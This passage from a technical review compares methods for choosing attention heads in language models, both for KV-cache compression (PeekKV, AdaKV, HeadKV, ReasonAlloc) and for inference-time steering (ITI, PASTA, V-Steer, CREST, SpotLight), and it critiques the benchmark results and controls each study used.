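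PeekKV and AdaKV divide memory in nearly opposite ways. Suppose one head has weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 on five tokens, another has 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the two heads share room for four entries. AdaKV gives one entry to the first head and three to the second, because the four largest weights are 0.90, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. PeekKV's proportional rule, ignoring its minimum and ceiling, gives three to the first and one to the second.

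AdaKV's division preserves more of the attention measured at that moment (1.65 against 1.28). But a head copying an identifier needs many tokens available even though it uses one at a time, which is probably why giving more memory to sharply focused heads can work better.

### Accuracy with the same amount of memory

Go and Park compared the methods on four benchmarks: RULER (13 artificial long-context tasks, with prompts of about 16,000 tokens), LongBench, HumanEval's programming problems, and a test of calling software tools. CriticalKV-HeadKV combines HeadKV's profile with a different rule for choosing tokens. The percentages give the share of the prompt's cache that each method could keep.

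| Model and method | RULER, 10% | LongBench, 1.5% | Tool calling, 20% | HumanEval, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, full cache | 93.9 | 50.8 | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| AdaKV | 81.0 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| HeadKV | 80.6 | 47.3 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| CriticalKV-HeadKV | 81.6 | 47.6 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| PeekKV | 89.9 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| **Mistral-7B**, full cache | 85.8 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 |
| AdaKV | 61.9 | 36.7 | 3.3 | 21.3 |
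| HeadKV | 67.1 | 38.8 | 44.7 | 35.4 |
| CriticalKV-HeadKV | 74.9 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 36.6 |
| PeekKV | 75.9 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 |

On RULER with Llama, PeekKV scored 4.0 points below the full cache, the best method with an advance profile scored 12.3 below, and AdaKV scored 12.9 below. Methods with advance profiles did better on tool calling with Llama and on HumanEval with Mistral. HeadKV beat AdaKV in seven of the eight columns, which fits the earlier finding that its static ranking was usually closer to the full-output ranking. Go and Park didn't test DuoAttention or RazorAttention.

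Some of these differences are too small to be reliable given the number of questions. If two methods disagreed on a fifth of the items, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 points on RULER, 5 on tool calling and 7 on HumanEval. The RULER result for Llama is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. On HumanEval, PeekKV leads by eight of 164 problems with Llama and trails by nine with Mistral, and both differences are within the margin.

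The methods' scores mostly converged as the memory budget grew. On LongBench with Llama, PeekKV led the best profile by 1.1 points at a 1.5% budget, tied with it at 3% and trailed it by 0.1 at 5%. On HumanEval with Llama, PeekKV's lead fell from 4.9 points to 0.6 when the budget rose from 40% to 50%. The profiles' lead on tool calling with Llama also shrank, from 4.3 points at 20% to 1.7 at 40%. This makes sense, since the choice of heads matters less when there is enough memory for most of them.

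On RULER with Mistral, however, CriticalKV-HeadKV led by 3.0 points at a 1.7% budget and by 3.8 at 3%. The two methods tied at 7%, and PeekKV led at 10% and 30%. So even on retrieval tasks, a fixed profile can be the better choice when the memory budget is very small.

### Separating the choice of heads from the choice of tokens

PeekKV gets both its head scores and its token scores from the first content token, so its overall accuracy doesn't show which set of scores matters more. Using Llama, Go and Park replaced each set in turn with scores from the prefill stage.

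| Source of scores | RULER, 10% | HumanEval, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and tokens from the first content token | 89.9 | 72.0 |
| Heads from the first content token, tokens from prefill | 89.3 | 66.5 |
| Heads and tokens from prefill | 78.7 | 62.2 |

On RULER, taking the token scores from prefill lowered the score by 0.6 points, and taking the head scores from prefill as well brought the loss to 11.2 points. Nearly all of that loss came from choosing the wrong heads. On HumanEval, taking the token scores from prefill lowered the score by 5.5 points, and taking the head scores too lowered it by another 4.3, though these are differences of nine and seven problems.

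The result for tokens on RULER may not hold for other models. With Mistral, CriticalKV-HeadKV scored 7.8 points higher than HeadKV on RULER, and the two methods differ only in how they choose tokens.

The test may also exaggerate the effect of timing, because it put prefill scores into a formula that favors sharp attention, whereas methods designed for prefill attention do the reverse. *ChampionKV* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the peak of a head's attention, but measures it at the end of the prompt and gives more memory to heads with lower peaks. It performed similarly to AdaKV. On RULER with Llama-3.1-70B, ChampionKV led by 1.3 points with 20% of the cache and 2.1 with 40%, but AdaKV had the better LongBench average at most budgets in two smaller models. A rule designed for prefill attention might therefore have lost less than 11.2 points in Go and Park's test. AdaKV itself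 lost 8.9, so timing probably still matters a lot.

Even among output tokens, the choice of token affects accuracy more than the rank correlations suggest. On RULER, the first output token ranks heads almost as well as the first content token, but with 3% of the cache it gave 61.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the first content token and 66.4% for the last 32 prompt tokens. The correlation probably misses errors in the few heads that need most of the memory, although poor token scores may also have contributed. Using eight output tokens raised accuracy to 89.3%, or 90.0% when format tokens were skipped, so a single token is a rather noisy basis for choosing heads.

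These tests show that adapting to the input helps only when the signal comes from the right stage, but not how much of PeekKV's advantage comes from adapting. HeadKV's profile also uses attention during decoding, but it is built from artificial needle tests with a different score. A fairer control would average PeekKV's own content-token scores over a varied calibration set and use the same budgets for every input. If accuracy stayed near 89.9, a static choice would be enough, and HeadKV's profile would be a poor one.

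Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, argue that profiling heads in advance can't be enough. They call a head rigid if the entropy of its attention stays below 0.00001 throughout a text, meaning nearly all its attention goes to one place, and dynamic otherwise. Their heat maps show heads changing category between texts, but the paper doesn't give a count. A head can also change category when its attention barely changes, if its highest entropy is just below the threshold on one text and just above it on another.

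PeekKV selects heads once per input rather than at every decoding step, and the prompt tokens it deletes are gone for the rest of the answer. The method works well if the heads that matter at one content token also matter later, or if the budgets are large enough to compensate when they don't. Go and Park didn't test a version that reselects heads during the output, and most of their tasks have fairly short answers.

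Results from Xu and colleagues' own system are weak evidence that longer answers are harder. The system chooses which cache entries to keep only after the model has written some output. This compression lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average over 16 LongBench datasets only from 48.9 to 48.6, but the score for summaries of government reports fell from 35.2 to 30.0, which accounts for most of the drop in the average. These summaries are long, which may be why an early choice works badly for them.

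### Heads for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an early mistake can affect more of the output. In *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that need their full cache during such outputs. They used gates like DuoAttention's but trained them by reinforcement learning. The model solved mathematics problems with its gates partly closed, and the training rewarded correct final answers while penalising open gates. The model could already solve all 3,000 problems, with solutions of up to 8,000 tokens.

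Like DuoAttention, the method produces one fixed list. The table compares the two lists in a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B when 60% of the groups kept only the first 16 and most recent 64 tokens.

| Test | Full cache | Heads chosen for reasoning | DuoAttention's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Math500) | 83.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 62.6 | 51.8 | 40.4 |
| Reasoning over long inputs (LongReason) | 49.3 | 45.3 | 35.3 |

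When only 20% of the groups were restricted, the model scored 84.4 on Math500 with either list, so the choice of heads mattered only under tighter limits. The errors also differed. Restricting DuoAttention's heads mostly made the model reason until it ran out of space, while restricting the heads chosen for reasoning led to repetition and wrong answers.

Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning and retrieval depend on different heads. This is plausible, but their method differs from DuoAttention in both training text and objective. Training DuoAttention's gates on reasoning text with its original objective would show whether the reward for correct answers was necessary.

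The results are also good evidence for static selection. The heads were chosen on mathematics problems with outputs of at most 8,000 tokens, and the same list worked better than DuoAttention's on programming and on contexts of 70,000 tokens. A fixed list can therefore transfer well if the calibration makes the model do the right kind of work. Du and colleagues acknowledge that choosing heads for each query would be more flexible, but it is unclear whether this would justify the extra computation.

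Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAlloc*, do change the budgets during the output. They found that the division of memory between layers varied much less between tasks than between models, so they set it once in advance. Within each layer, they reset the heads' budgets every 128 tokens:

1. They score every stored token for every head, based on attention and on how much the token repeats other stored tokens.
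2. They find the highest-scoring entries that fit in the layer's budget and count how many belong to each head.
3. They take the square roots of these counts and divide the memory in proportion, with a minimum of roughly a quarter of an equal share for each head.

If two heads have 90 and 10 of the top entries, the square roots are about 9.5 and 3.2, so the heads get 75% and 25% of the memory. The square root and the minimum guard against a feedback loop in which a head that loses most of its tokens has few left to score highly, gets even less memory the next time, and might never recover.

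The tests of the method's parts used AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems, and a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 50.4% with a full cache. The column headings give the average number of tokens kept.

| Method | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 10.4 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 49.2 |
| Unequal layer budgets only | 13.3 | 30.8 | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Changing head budgets only | 17.5 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
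| Both | 20.0 | 32.1 | 49.2 | 50.4 |

Changing the head budgets helped most when memory was very tight, raising accuracy from 10.4% to 17.5%. With eight attempts per problem, that is 17 more correct answers out of 240, although attempts at the same problem aren't independent. At 1,024 tokens the gain was 0.4 points, and at 2,048 tokens accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with equal budgets.

This doesn't establish that the heads need to be chosen again, because the comparison is with equal budgets, and unequal budgets set once might have produced the same gain. Liu and colleagues say that the heads' usefulness fluctuates from step to step, but their heat map shows differences between heads, not changes over time. They could test the claim by freezing the head budgets after the first 128 tokens, or by using each head's average budget from other problems.

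## Steering a model through a fixed set of heads

Steering changes what heads contribute so that the model behaves differently, whereas cache compression limits what they can read. *REAL* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to select heads linked to a behaviour, compute a direction for each from its activations, and add that direction to the head's output while the model generates. Other methods shift the heads' attention towards chosen tokens. Most methods of both kinds use the same heads for the whole output, although the active heads may change from token to token.

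### Two methods from 2023

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and ran each question through the model with true and false answers. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output at the last token. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 best heads out of 1,024 and changed their outputs at every generated token:

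new output = output + ασθ

Here θ points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. The method adds the same vector at every token, regardless of the head's output there. This amounts to adding one constant vector per layer, which can be built into the model's weights.

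Steering the selected heads raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 30.5 to 42.3, while steering all heads raised it to 35.4, each at its best strength. This is a good reason to steer only some heads, but it is weak evidence that these particular heads were the right ones, because there was no comparison with 48 random heads. *COMPASS* (2026) points out that a head's output can differ between right and wrong answers without affecting the next token, so it scores heads by whether they push the first generated token towards tokens that precede correct answers.

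PASTA, the attention-shifting method of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, lets a user mark part of the prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a certain format. In the selected heads, it multiplies the attention on all other tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A head with 20% of its attention on the instruction ends up with

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 96%

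The heads were chosen by steering each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranking them by the model's performance on each task, and keeping those in the top k for every task. In LLaMA-7B, k values of 300, 400 and 500 gave 25, 53 and 86 heads. Four unrelated rankings would share 1,024 × (k/1,024)⁴ heads on average, or about 8, 24 and 58. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the same procedure kept between 52 and 153 heads, compared with 43 to 167 expected by chance. The best heads to steer therefore overlapped only moderately across tasks in LLaMA-7B, and hardly more than chance in GPT-J.

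Steering still worked well when the heads were selected without the test task. LLaMA-7B averaged 85.9 across the four tasks, compared with 73.5 for a prompt with worked examples. Including the test task in the selection raised the average to 95.5, and heads chosen for that task alone gave 96.6. The gap was larger in GPT-J, where the shared list averaged 85.2 and task-specific heads averaged 93.3. On the formatting task, LLaMA-7B did worse with every head steered than with no steering.

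### Choosing heads at the first output token

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied prompts in which a system instruction conflicts with a user's, for example "answer in English" and "answer in French". The model should follow the system instruction but usually doesn't. Their method, V-Steer, scores heads at the last prompt position, where the model produces the first output token y. For each head, it calculates how much each instruction contributes to that token's logit:

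contribution = Σⱼ aⱼ (Ovⱼ · u)

The sum runs over the instruction's tokens, and u is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of y. For each input, V-Steer selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. It then multiplies the selected heads' values in the KV cache by 3.5 for the system instruction and by 0.25 for the user's. The edit remains in place for the rest of the output.

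The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four kinds of prompt. Accuracy is the share of outputs that followed the system instruction.

| Heads steered | Accuracy | Outputs that became repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not reported |
| Selected by V-Steer | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected using gradients | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected by V-Steer | 9.8% | 0.38% |

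Heads chosen at the first token can beat random ones over a whole output, which could run to 600 tokens here. The 20-point gap is hard to interpret because the random half may differ from the selected heads in number and in layers. The last row is more convincing, because steering all the other heads did almost nothing. Steering all heads was slightly more accurate than steering the selected ones on all four kinds of prompt, although Zeng and colleagues write that their selection matches or beats every alternative. The benefit of selection here is fewer repetitive outputs, which were rare in any case.

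Choosing heads at the last prompt position worked poorly for cache compression. It may work better here because V-Steer measures what a head writes, not only where it attends. The task also helps, since the first word of an answer in French already shows which instruction the model is following. Instructions that conflict over how the answer should end would be a harder test.

Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, choose heads at the first decoding step. Since they start generation from the final prompt token, this is the same forward pass that V-Steer uses. Their method, CodeSteer, helps models predict the output of obfuscated programs, which contain misleading names and useless statements. A program-analysis tool finds the statements that connect the input to the output and gives their tokens weights pₖ.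 Each head's score is

score = average over the calibration set of Σₖ aₖpₖ

CodeSteer keeps about the top quarter of heads in each of the late layers it steers, and shifts their attention towards the weighted tokens. The token weights can change as the model generates output, but the heads stay the same for every program and decoding step. On one benchmark, obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%, and steering raised it to 77.4%. Steering improved accuracy in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. These gains don't show whether the choice of heads mattered, because Rong and colleagues compared CodeSteer with no steering and with prompts that point out the important statements, not with other choices of heads.

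### Choosing heads at the ends of reasoning steps

In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues present CREST, which scores heads at many points in an output and aims to shorten the reasoning that some models write before answering. They split this reasoning into steps at blank lines and labelled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often signals checking or a new approach. For each head, they trained a probe to recognise non-linear steps from the head's output at the blank line. Some probes exceeded 85% accuracy, but accuracy was near chance at randomly sampled tokens, so the heads may carry this information mainly at the ends of steps.

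CREST intervenes only at those points. If x is a selected head's output and v is the direction of its average output on non-linear steps, scaled to length 1, CREST calculates

x − (x · v)v

and rescales the result to the original length of x. The heads are fixed in advance, but the method chooses its moments.

The paper is inconsistent about how many heads to steer. A preliminary experiment uses the top 7% and the method description specifies 10%, but the default is 38%, which worked best when the number was varied. In the paper's 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 298 of 784 heads. The 38% figure was chosen using competition problems that also appear in the test results, so the results on those problems may be slightly inflated.

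In the preliminary experiment, steering the top 7% of heads changed the number of reasoning steps, while steering the bottom 7% hardly did. This shows that the probe's ranking is informative. But the best heads are more common in deeper layers, and the control heads weren't matched by layer.

The fixed list transferred fairly well to new tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues calibrated CREST only on mathematics, but in a 32-billion-parameter model it shortened outputs on programming, science and planning tasks by 12% to 20%, and accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.6 points. In Qwen3-30B, outputs on the same tasks were at most 6% shorter.

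### Adapting the strength instead of the heads

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid choosing heads altogether. Their method, SpotLight, applies to every head in every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. It measures the share c of a head's attention that falls on the marked instructions. If c is below a target t, it multiplies those weights by t/c and rescales, which gives

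new share = t / (1 − c + t)

With the usual target of 10%, a head's share of attention on the instructions rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, but a share of 20% does not change.

On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions, Llama-3.1-8B satisfied every instruction in 51% of prompts with SpotLight, 44% with PASTA and 42% without steering. SpotLight did better than PASTA in all seven models tested. But the two methods differ in both which heads they steer and how strongly. Applying SpotLight's rule to PASTA's heads would show which difference matters.

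These results also suggest that steering every head is harmful mainly when the steering is too strong. PASTA raises a head's attention to the highlighted text from 20% to 96%, leaving 4% for the rest of the text, while SpotLight leaves that head unchanged. When Venkateswaran and Contractor applied SpotLight's rule to a single layer, or to a single head in one layer, the model often did worse than with no steering.

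### Whether to choose heads again at each token

SpotLight changes different heads at different tokens, but it selects heads that attend too little to the instructions, not heads that are active. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) comes closer to per-step selection. For each token that a vision-language model generates, it selects the half of each layer's heads that are most sensitive to the relevant parts of the image and strengthens their attention to those parts. In text models, *GAPS* (2026) selects neurons, rather than heads, in advance and combines this selection with a gate that it recalculates from the current activations.

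No published study seems to compare steering through a fixed set of heads with steering through a set reselected at each token, while keeping the rest of the method the same. Existing controls show that some fixed sets work better than others, but they don't test whether changing the set during generation would work better still.

V-Steer would be a convenient method for this test. Zeng and colleagues estimate that its scoring and editing take about as much computation as one decoding step, so repeating them for every token is feasible, though it would slow generation. The scoring would have to use the original values, because the edit changes which instruction dominates. Researchers could then compare steering with the first token's heads throughout against selecting the same number of heads again at each token. A third condition could control for timing by applying each new set at a random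 later token.

Choosing heads again would gain little if the relevant ones stay the same throughout an output. *ASCD* (2025) found some evidence of this in vision-language models. The heads that attend disproportionately to text stayed largely the same across prompts, image collections and output lengths, even when the images changed from ordinary photographs to chest X-rays. But this result is based on how often each head ranks near the top, so it could hide changes between individual tokens. Another option is to score heads over whole outputs before fixing the set. *MaskCD* (2025) does this by counting how often each head attends strongly to the image across all the tokens of 500 image descriptions. This includes heads that matter only late in an answer, which a score from the first token could miss.

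### Why steering may tolerate unstable heads

A fixed set may steer well even if the active heads keep changing, likely in part because steering often uses large sets. Going by Lin and colleagues' published averages, a static list of 100 retrieval heads contains nearly all the retrieval heads active at a given step in Llama-3.1-8B. If the heads behind other behaviours are similarly concentrated, a list as long as CREST's would contain most of the heads needed at each step. None of the steering studies measured this overlap, and it may be lower for behaviours other than copying.

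Another likely reason is that steering an idle head may have little effect, though this depends on the method. The table shows the effect on two heads under the usual settings, calculated from the formulas. V-Steer doesn't change attention, so its row gives the attention weight that would have the same effect on the output.

| Method | Head with 20% on the marked text | Head with 0.1% on the marked text |
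|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 96% | 9.1% |
| V-Steer | equivalent to 70% | equivalent to 0.35% |
| SpotLight | 20% | 9.1% |

V-Steer barely affects an idle head because it scales what the head already reads. Similarly, CREST removes part of a head's output, so it does nothing if that part is absent. PASTA and SpotLight change an idle head noticeably, and inference-time intervention shifts the output of every selected head, whether or not the head is active. Even small shifts could add up over hundreds of heads.

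V-Steer's random half comes closest to testing this tolerance. On average, it contains about half of the heads that V-Steer would select, yet it achieved 72% of the improvement. A list can therefore miss many of the right heads and still steer the model fairly well. But the random half missed the same heads throughout each output, so this result doesn't show what happens when the right heads change from token to token.

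An explanation has to meet a stricter standard than a steering method does. The claim that a certain head makes the model truthful is wrong wherever that head is inactive and other heads produce the truthful output. Successful steering can't establish such a claim, because it may work through heads that the model wasn't using. With inference-time intervention, the added vector would reach the residual stream even if the head's own output were zero.
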